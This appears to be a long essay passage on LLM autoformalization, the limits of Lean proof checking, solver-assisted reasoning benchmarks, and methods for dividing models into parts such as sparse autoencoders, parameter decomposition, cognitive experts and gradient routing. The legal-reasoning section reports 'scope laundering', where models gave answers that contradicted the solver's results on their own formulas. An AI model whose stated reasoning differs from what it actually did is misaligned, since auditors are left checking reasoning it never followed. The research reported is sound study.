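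The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) explains that a formula always needs to come with a vocabulary and a statement of what each symbol means. Often it also needs a background theory, where the premise about mortality belongs. Most of the systems the survey reviews produce only the formula.

Even the choice of vocabulary affects what a solver can do later. A formalisation of "Every student passed some exam" could use a relation between a student and an exam, or a single property, PassedSomeExam. Both are accurate, but the second can't record which exam a student passed. A formaliser may also have to turn one name into several objects. Saba's *Let's Be Objective about Large Language Models* gives a short text in which "Barcelona" is a place someone visited, a football club that beat Real Madrid and a population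 preparing to vote.

Mathematical prose can also leave out necessary conditions. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the theorem "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". The Lean version it labels faithful adds the unstated condition that the set is not empty. Without this condition the theorem is false, because the empty set is compact but has no point where a maximum could occur.

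Some systems show people the missing premises. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a design in which a model asked "Was Jackson Pollock trained by Leonardo da Vinci?" first writes out the premises it needs, then translates them for a solver. A reader can check whether those premises are true, although the model may still have left one out.

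### What a checked proof guarantees

As Lee (2026) writes in *(auto)formalization, but why*, a proof checker establishes a formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions that the proof uses. The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November 2026 shows what people still have to do.

The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to any other by the shortest route. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Hirsch originally asked whether the diameter is at most n − d, where n is the number of flat sides and d the number of dimensions. For a cube, both the diameter and n − d are 3. Santos found a counterexample in 2010, and researchers turned to whether the diameter is always at most some polynomial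 in n and d. Kalai (2026) recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that he ran a collaborative project in 2010 to try to settle this question. OpenAI's paper settles the question by constructing polytopes whose diameter grows faster than any polynomial.

Mathematicians posed the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and an unnamed OpenAI model produced the 57-page proof that it is false. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed how far people steered the model. Lean checked the formal proof, and Huiberts accepts the result because of the Lean certificate, without having looked at the proof. Someone who understands both Lean and the mathematics must still confirm that the Lean code defines polytopes, edges and diameters as mathematicians do.

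The result is strong evidence that formal checking is valuable, but it doesn't show that reasoning can be moved out of the network, because the model found the argument and Lean only verified it.

Formal statements can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any proof of it.

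An error that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately created such an error in a formal version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal version required a subtraction to give 0 instead of requiring two numbers to be equal. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as adding up to every even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six kernel checks, which verify each step, but 3 + 3 was the correct sum for only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested.

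Checking the statement can be a large task in itself. The Xena post reports that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, proved by a system from Axiom, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post also looks at OpenAI's collection of 722 papers from October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, the Lean code for the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture proves only a corollary.

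Formal checking still makes a practical difference. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a notice from OpenAI warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The Xena post mentions three papers without Lean code that have since been retracted because of a sign error.

A correct theorem can also come with a faulty written explanation. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT-6 a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to put the argument into Lean, and it returned a correct proof with the right factors. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

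They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five. They say that Lean confirms the theorem but that the paper's own argument needs a separate review. This matters most to people who want to learn from the proof or reuse its intermediate results.

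### How to judge whether a formalisation is faithful

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines a correct formalisation as one that allows everything the user intended and nothing else. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days, the formula "days ≤ 31" wrongly allows a return on day 31, and "days ≤ 29" wrongly rejects one on day 30. No program can compare a formula with what the user meant, because only the user knows that, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

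The weakest test is whether the formal code compiles. The misstated version of Fermat's theorem would pass it. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, counts a formal statement as correct only if it compiles and is faithful to the original.

For logic problems, researchers most often check whether the solver reaches the expected answer. Brunello and colleagues point out that a wrong formula can also lead to that answer. If a model wrote ∀x Mortal(x), which means everything is mortal, the solver would still correctly conclude that Socrates is mortal.

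Comparing the formula with an expert's version is stricter, but the two may use different vocabularies, and the expert may be wrong. The survey cites several analyses that found errors in FOLIO's reference formulas. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer method, which matches individual phrases of the original with parts of the formal statement and judges each match in context.

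In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) check formalisations without a reference formula. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 formalise 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, translate the formulas back into English and formalise that English again. A solver then checked whether the two formulas for each rule were equivalent. If they weren't, a model looked for the faulty step and tried to repair it.

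Some rules failed the check even after repairs, and their meaning drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as that of the rules that passed. A small language model measured the drift by comparing the back-translated English with the original. A rule can pass the check and still be mistranslated, because a model that misreads "may" as "must" could make the same mistake both times and produce matching formulas.

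Studies disagree about how well language models translate text into logic, and Brunello and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in the task. A single figure for how often the translations are faithful would therefore mean little at present. Frontier reasoning models do well when researchers supply the vocabulary. Choosing a good vocabulary is a separate skill, which no work in the survey evaluates directly.

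### Formal and plain reasoning on the same problems

Canoğlu and Qara compared ordinary written reasoning with two formal methods. One translates the whole problem into logic and gives it to a prover. The other, their own hybrid, has the model write a proof in ordinary language, citing the premises behind each step. The prover checks each step separately and keeps those it can derive. If the model's verdict is "uncertain", the prover tries to settle the question from the original premises and the steps it has kept.

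| Average of five models, % correct | Reasoning in words | Whole problem formalised | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FOLIO (written by experts) | 80.9 | 77.5 | 88.4 |
| ProverQA (six to nine steps) | 65.0 | 71.5 | 78.8 |
| ProofWriter | 87.0 | 97.2 | 96.8 |
| PrOntoQA | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Formalising the whole problem worked very well on ProofWriter, whose wording is easy to translate, but did worse than plain reasoning on FOLIO. One bad formula can ruin an entire translation. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each sentence right, it would translate a ten-sentence problem correctly only 74% of the time. Checking steps separately limits the damage, because a step that fails to translate drops out.

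The prover helped mainly by finishing proofs that the models had left incomplete. Across the four tests, it correctly changed 326 answers from "uncertain" to true or false and wrongly changed 19. On ProverQA, this raised accuracy from 65.0% for the models' own verdicts to 78.8%. The gain could be smaller for larger models, which might leave fewer proofs unfinished. Small differences on FOLIO are weak evidence because its reference formulas contain errors.

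He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, tested a wider range of problems with GPT-4o, now an old model. The table gives the best result among the solver versions they tried.

| GPT-4o, % correct | Reasoning in words | With a solver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 94.6 | 87.7 |
| The same kind of problem with large numbers | 69.1 | 78.0 |
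| Hard zebra puzzles | 8.9 | 62.1 |
| Conclusions from everyday and scientific facts (EntailmentBank) | 81.8 | 27.4 |

A zebra puzzle gives clues about who lives in which house and what each person eats, drinks or owns. With five houses and six features, there are about three trillion possible arrangements. The clues state almost everything needed to solve the puzzle, and a solver can test possibilities and backtrack reliably. EntailmentBank problems, by contrast, need little searching, but they depend on rules that ordinary readers supply without noticing, and GPT-4o often left these rules out of its code.

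The EntailmentBank result probably exaggerates the harm, because GPT-4o wrote that code without seeing a worked example. On zebra puzzles, such an example raised accuracy with the same programming language from 28.9% to 58.8%. But even a good example might not have supplied the missing rules.

Checking individual steps also helps when the problem is fully stated. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked models to write proofs with abstract symbols, which have no everyday meaning to interpret. Models often made a faulty inference in a proof and then rejected the same inference when they saw it alone. A mechanical checker applies the same standard in both cases, so a model could use it to find and correct these errors.

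### Contracts, statutes and everyday argument

Legal text relies on unstated assumptions, even though it is more precise than everyday language. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether statements followed from clauses in real non-disclosure agreements, contradicted them or did neither.

The researchers first relabelled 400 examples from an existing dataset by strict logic. They moved 71 from "follows" to "neither", and only 14 the other way. One clause, for example, allows a recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The conclusion that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement follows only if the agreement states that purpose, which the clause doesn't say. This premise is left out, like the one about Socrates, but it could easily be false. Two trained annotators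 agreed on only 81% of labels, and most of their disagreements were over whether a statement needed such an assumption.

| % correct | Reasoning in words | Model reasons over its own formulas | Solver reasons over the formulas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
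| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Always answering "neither" would score 48%. The solver beat plain reasoning only with Claude's formulas, even though strict labels should favour a solver. The other models' formulas were often too incomplete or faulty for strict deduction to help. The solver also made Claude's answers more cautious. Claude answered "follows" when the right answer was "neither" in 20.3% of all its answers with plain reasoning, but in only 3.9% with the solver.

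The middle column needs careful reading because the models were supposed to classify each case as a solver would, but all of them sometimes gave answers that contradicted the solver's result on the same formulas. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Such an answer may be correct, but an auditor who checked the formulas would be checking reasoning the model did not follow.

Formalisation can still help lawyers by showing where readings differ. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) used nine frontier models to formalise ten provisions of EU law, then used a solver to find cases that pairs of versions would decide differently. Formulas with similar structures did not reliably give similar decisions. Some of the disagreements matched controversies in legal commentary, so the solver had found questions that lawyers would need to settle whichever formula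 they used.

Everyday argument is harder still because many of its rules have exceptions. Suppose a model formalises "birds fly" as "every bird flies", and the text later includes the sentence "penguins are birds that don't fly". Once the text mentions a particular penguin, the premises contradict each other, and in standard first-order logic a prover can derive any statement from a contradiction. Solvers can detect the contradiction and identify the formulas that cause it, but someone then has to decide whether the speaker meant "most birds", had forgotten about penguins or was simply wrong.

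## Can a model be divided into parts, one for each ability?

A database or a solver moves some work outside the network, but the rest still runs on one set of mixed weights. Engineers could try to divide those weights too, either by looking for parts in a trained model or by choosing the parts first and training the model to keep to them.

### Splitting hidden states into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a long list:

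hidden state ≈ Σ (strength of feature i) × (direction of feature i)

The autoencoder's loss combines the squared error of this sum with a penalty for using many features at once. The list can have many more features than the hidden state has numbers, so the autoencoder can find features in superposition. In the earlier example with three features in two dimensions, it can represent the two numbers of the hidden state (−0.5, 0.87) with one feature, "Lima". It can't recover features that cancel out, as those three did when all were active.

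A transcoder, like the one in the Dallas experiment, has the same form, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features describe a step of the computation.

Both methods approximate the model with a simpler function and lose accuracy in doing so. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) cites a test in which an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 would have after 10% of its training. The simpler function also has a different form from the network's weights, which makes it hard to use a discovery about features to edit the weights precisely.

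### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves, expressing each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction.

A model's weights alone don't determine how to divide it into parts. Suppose a layer doubles both numbers in its input. One part could double the first number and another the second. Or one part could add the sum of the two numbers to both outputs, while another adds their difference (the first minus the second) to the first output and subtracts it from the second. Both divisions turn (3, 0) into (6, 0), but the first uses only one active part and the second uses two. If inputs usually contain only one nonzero number, the first division describes the computation more simply.

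Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at Goodfire, built a method called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition) on this idea. A separate network estimates how important each piece is for each token, from 0 to 1. The training program then weakens the pieces, though never below their importance, and checks whether the model's output changes. In words, the loss is

β₁ × (output error after the most harmful weakening) + β₂ × (output error after random weakening) + β₃ × (total importance) + β₄ × (extra penalty for pieces in frequent use) + β₅ × (difference from the original weights)

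The search for harmful combinations guards against overlooking pieces that cancel each other out. Removing both pieces changes nothing, but removing either one alone does damage. If a test removed them only together, both would wrongly appear unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Nearly 10,000 pieces remained in use after training, and on average 205 of them mattered for each token. The table shows how well the model predicted new text when the pieces replaced its original matrices.

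| Version of the model | Loss | Share of original training needed for the same loss, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.71 | 100 |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82 |
| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27 |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12 |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8 |

The pieces therefore add up to almost the whole model, but the few that the method marks as important for a token leave out a good deal. A longer search for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces also broke the model. The divergence from its original output was 0.8 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches may not be desirable.

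A newer method has reached a much larger model, though only part of it. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each piece of a weight matrix to one feature of the hidden state, and the piece is active only when its feature is. Their method, ASPD, minimises

(error in the matrix's output) + λ₁ × (error in rebuilding the hidden state) + λ₂ × (penalty for active features)

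In practice, Cao and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and replaced the penalty with a fixed average of 32 active features per token. VPD learns partly from changes in the model's final output, which give a weak signal about a matrix many layers earlier. ASPD instead checks each matrix at its own output. The largest model they used it on was Qwen-3-8B, where they decomposed one attention matrix out of roughly 250 matrices in the layers. They also decomposed all 72 matrices in the layers of GPT-2 Small, into a total of 442,368 pieces.

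To test whether the pieces made sense, ASPD's developers showed a language model four passages that activated one piece and one passage that activated a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For the matrix in Qwen, the language model succeeded 57% of the time with ASPD's pieces and 22% with VPD's. VPD's result rose to 34% when the developers added a loss term like ASPD's and ignored pieces with low importance.

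To test editing, Cao and colleagues deleted the pieces that most affected a chosen feature, then measured how much that feature and all the others changed. In Qwen, the chosen feature accounted for only 5.3% of the total change. That was 6.7 times its share when they deleted random pieces, but almost 95% of the change still fell on other features.

### Why small pieces don't add up to an ability

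Even a perfect list of a model's pieces would not show which ones make up "reasoning" or "knowledge". In GPT-2 Small, Cao and colleagues found a piece that is active around names such as NBC, ABC and Fox, and that connects strongly to another piece active in news contexts generally. That connection might help the model interpret a sentence, recall that NBC is a broadcaster or guess that an unfamiliar organisation in the same list is one too. The piece does the same thing in each case, so the ability it serves depends only on the task.

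Researchers also traced how a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some pieces of the model respond to repeated names, and others help to rule out "John". Deleting one pair of pieces sharply weakened the attention pattern used to rule out "John". Working out who receives the drink counts as reasoning, but detecting a repeated name is also useful for grammar, copying and many other tasks.

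Grouping pieces that are often active together wouldn't solve this. Questions like the one about Kenya would always activate both the pieces that recall latitudes and the pieces that compare them, so a program that looked only at co-occurrence could easily put them all in one "geography questions" group. To separate them, someone has to decide beforehand that recall and comparison are different categories, then supply tasks that each need only one of the two.

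### Four experts with human labels

A developer can impose the categories during training instead. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, divided two models with a billion weights each into experts for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, loosely modelled on networks in the human brain. They copied every layer four times, once for each expert, and added a small router that sends each token to one of them. Training had three stages:

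1. Train the experts on 3,055 worked answers. GPT-4o had labelled each phrase with one of the four domains, and a phrase trained only the expert with its label.
2. Freeze the experts and train the router on the same answers.
3. Train everything together on 939,000 ordinary instructions and responses, with no rule to keep the experts apart.

After the last stage of training, the router still sent mathematical text mostly to the logic expert and text about feelings mostly to the social expert. In the early layers of the Llama model, it sent most tokens to the language expert.

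Removing the logic expert substantially lowered scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. Other abilities were harder to separate. Removing the world expert also lowered scores on social questions in one benchmark, and removing the language expert usually reduced scores to chance on everything except competition mathematics. An engineer could therefore remove the social expert from a mathematics assistant with little loss of performance, but could not remove the language expert and expect the rest to work.

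AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the divided models with undivided ones trained on the same data. They also tested experts that had received random phrases in the first stage.

| Average score on six tests | OLMo-2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undivided | 37.7 | 35.8 |
| Four experts, random phrases | 37.6 | 33.6 |
| Four experts, labelled phrases | 38.7 | 36.3 |
| Same, least relevant expert removed | 39.2 | 37.4 |

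Dividing the model did not reduce accuracy overall here, but the gains are small. With all its experts, the divided Llama model scored lower than the undivided one on four of the six tests. Its largest gain, 3.4 points on a test of social reasoning, amounts to about 21 questions. The labels made more difference than the architecture, since the Llama model did clearly worse with random phrases as labels. The main drawback is memory use, because the layers take up about four times as much space. Computation rises less, since only one expert fully processes each token.

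In a later version of the same paper, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) extended the design to a model with three billion weights, which again matched or outperformed comparable models. For two of the benchmarks, the score they report with an expert removed is the best they got from removing one expert or none. Choosing the best result afterwards makes removal look more useful than it would be to someone who had to choose in advance.

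The design also doesn't allow the experts to be replaced independently. All four experts start as copies of the same trained layer, so each begins with whatever facts that layer contained. Nothing in the third stage stops the language expert from keeping those facts or learning new ones. Deleting the world expert therefore makes the model use a different copy without removing its knowledge of the world.

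### What ordinary experts learn

Many large models already contain experts, but Han and colleagues point out that developers adopted them largely for efficiency, since each token needs only a few. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) compares this arrangement to specialised regions of the brain. The comparison fits the layout better than the training, which rewards a router for good predictions and has no term for matching human categories.

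Developers often add a training term that works against such a match by spreading tokens evenly across experts, so that none goes unused. If each token went to one of eight experts, perfect balance would give each expert 12.5% of the tokens. If only 2% of tokens needed arithmetic, an expert that handled only arithmetic would be far below its share, and the term would push other tokens towards it. Each layer also has its own router, so the third expert in one layer may have nothing in common with the third expert in the next.

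The developers of Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, looked for specialisation by topic in 2024 and found no obvious pattern. Its router responded more to the form of the text, such as indentation in computer code. Later that year, the developers of OLMoE, which has many smaller experts, found some that favoured particular words or particular sources, including scientific papers and code. These models are now old, and different designs may well specialise differently. But an expert that favours scientific papers specialises in a kind of text rather than a single ability, because it would need to recall facts, follow arguments and interpret sentences.

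### Confining knowledge while the model learns

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the network whole but controls which weights may learn from which text:

change in a weight = −(step size) × (mask for this text) × (gradient)

The mask is 1 for weights that may change and 0 for the others. A developer could reserve a block of weights for biology, let labelled biology text change only that block, and delete the block after training. The mask sets most terms to zero in the formula for how one text affects another. Ordinary training never does this.

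The mask controls only where the model stores what it learns, so ordinary text still passes through the reserved block. Other abilities can come to depend on the block, and deleting it would then damage them. Switching the block off during training on ordinary text reduces this risk.

Cloud and colleagues found that the method could confine knowledge even when they labelled only some of the relevant text. They suggest that once the reserved weights can predict a topic, unlabelled text on that topic leaves less error for the other weights to learn from. In 2025 Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested an improved version by removing one language from a bilingual model and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, their method removed more of the target knowledge than filtering out the labelled text did, for the same damage elsewhere. Restoring the removed knowledge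 also took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard unlearning method.

Some knowledge still leaked into the ordinary weights from text that the labels missed. The leakage shrank as the models grew, but even the largest was small. A bigger obstacle to separating abilities is that the labels described topics and languages. Sending recall and reasoning to different weights would require labeling each within a single sentence. GPT-4o's labels for the four experts were an attempt at something similar.

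### Designs for whole systems

In 2024, Dietterich proposed replacing the single model with a system of separate components for language, common sense, facts about the world, memory of past events, the current situation, planning, formal reasoning and self-monitoring. Dietterich's main complaint is that a language model is a statistical model of a knowledge base, when people need the knowledge base itself. One example is a table of four business leaders, three in California and one in Oregon. Karen Lynch is not in the table. If asked where she works, a database would return "unknown", while a statistical model of the table would give California a probability of 75%. The correct answer is Rhode Island.

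This design stores facts in a knowledge graph, a network of statements such as "KTNV-TV is affiliated with ABC". The language component reads each message and updates a situation model, which records what both participants believe and want. The system then extends its plan for the conversation, fetches the facts it needs and writes a reply. For the Kenya question, the situation model would record the request to compare two capitals, the graph would supply their latitudes and the reasoning component would compare them.

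Dietterich wants to train the system end to end to predict the next phrase. But the training loss would not stop the language component from memorising facts, which is the problem this design is supposed to solve. Training would need something extra, such as hiding retrieved facts from the loss. Dietterich also lists as open questions how to fit general rules and continuing processes, such as a battery running down, into a graph of facts, and how to handle disagreement about what is true. The proposal is a research plan, with no results yet to compare with an undivided model.

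Large Concept Models, which Meta introduced in December 2024, make a narrower separation, between language and content. A fixed encoder turns each sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers meant to be the same in any language. The main network reads a series of these lists and predicts the list for the next sentence, which a fixed decoder then writes in the required language. Changing the output language doesn't require retraining the main network. Meta built a version with seven billion weights and reported that it summarised text in many languages better than ordinary models of the same size.

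A model trained to predict the code for a whole sentence may output an average of several plausible codes, a problem that token prediction doesn't have. Suppose the code for "Yes" is 1, the code for "No" is −1, and both are equally likely to come next. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0, which is the code for neither answer. Meta therefore also tried methods that generate one of the possible codes. SONAR-LLM, a successor from 2025, passes the predicted code through the decoder during training and scores the resulting words, much as ordinary language models are scored on the words they predict.

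On paper, this design separates translation well, but it leaves most of the other abilities mixed together. With the Kenya question, the encoder would have to interpret "la de Perú" and fill in the missing word to get "Peru's capital". The main network would still have to use the same weights to recall both latitudes and compare them. Ordinary models already come close to a shared form in their middle layers, so the main gain is that an engineer can replace the language at one point without changing anything else.

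### Are the five abilities natural joints?

All these designs assume that a model can be divided cleanly, but they place the divisions differently. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) uses six domains because brain maps are too coarse to separate more than six reliably, so the number depends partly on the resolution of the maps.

| Proposal | Parts |
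| --- | --- |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Language, logic, social reasoning, world knowledge |
| Han and colleagues | Language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning, social reasoning |
| *Cognitive Expert Language Models* | Sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social, abstract |
| Dietterich | Language, common sense, facts, past events, situation, planning, formal reasoning, self-monitoring |

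None of these has a part for translation, and only Dietterich's separates facts from the rest of what a model knows about the world. Individual cases are also hard to assign to one part. AlKhamissi and colleagues used physics problems to train the logic expert, but when GPT-4o sorted exam subjects for their tests, it put physics under world knowledge.

Researchers disagree about how the brain is organised, so comparing models with it can't settle whether a model can be divided into one part for each ability. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) contrasts the view that the whole brain consists of specialised modules with the view that it isn't modular at all, and describes networks that repeat one general-purpose module many times.

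The best evidence for natural divisions within a model comes from Han and colleagues, who used a program to group 46 tasks by which neurons the models used. They had chosen the tasks to represent four domains. The program was not given these domains but largely recovered them, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The pattern of overlap was also similar across six models from four families, and shared vocabulary did not fully explain the overlap. This is good evidence that training produces some divisions that people would recognise. But none of the four domains was recall, translation or gap-filling, so a model could show the same grouping without having separate parts for knowing a latitude and comparing it with another.

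The loss-curvature experiment suggests, unexpectedly, that much of arithmetic belongs with rare facts and memorised passages. If training naturally creates a division roughly between recall and reasoning, it may depend on how often the model uses something rather than what kind of thing it is.

### Imposing categories or finding them

When engineers impose the categories, they know from the start what each part is for. *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) argues that modules give clearer boundaries for control and that developers could retrain one without rebuilding the others. Imposing categories may take little data, since about 3,000 labelled answers were enough to give four experts lasting preferences. But a label can be wrong without anyone noticing. An auditor who trusted the label "world knowledge" might delete that expert and wrongly assume the facts were gone.

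Han and colleagues give a reason to let divisions form during training. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require deduction, a grasp of motives and some physics, all at once. Separate neurons would keep these from interfering with one another while the model reads, as well as protecting what it has learned. A division that forms this way presumably does so because it improves predictions, though Han and colleagues did not test that directly. It may still be useless to an engineer who needs to divide the model differently.

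For many jobs, a developer needs to draw only one boundary and can leave the rest to training. Someone who wants to remove knowledge of pathogens has to decide which texts count as dangerous, but doesn't need a theory of where recall ends and reasoning begins. Auditing an answer step by step requires many more boundaries, because each step has to match a real division in the model's computation.
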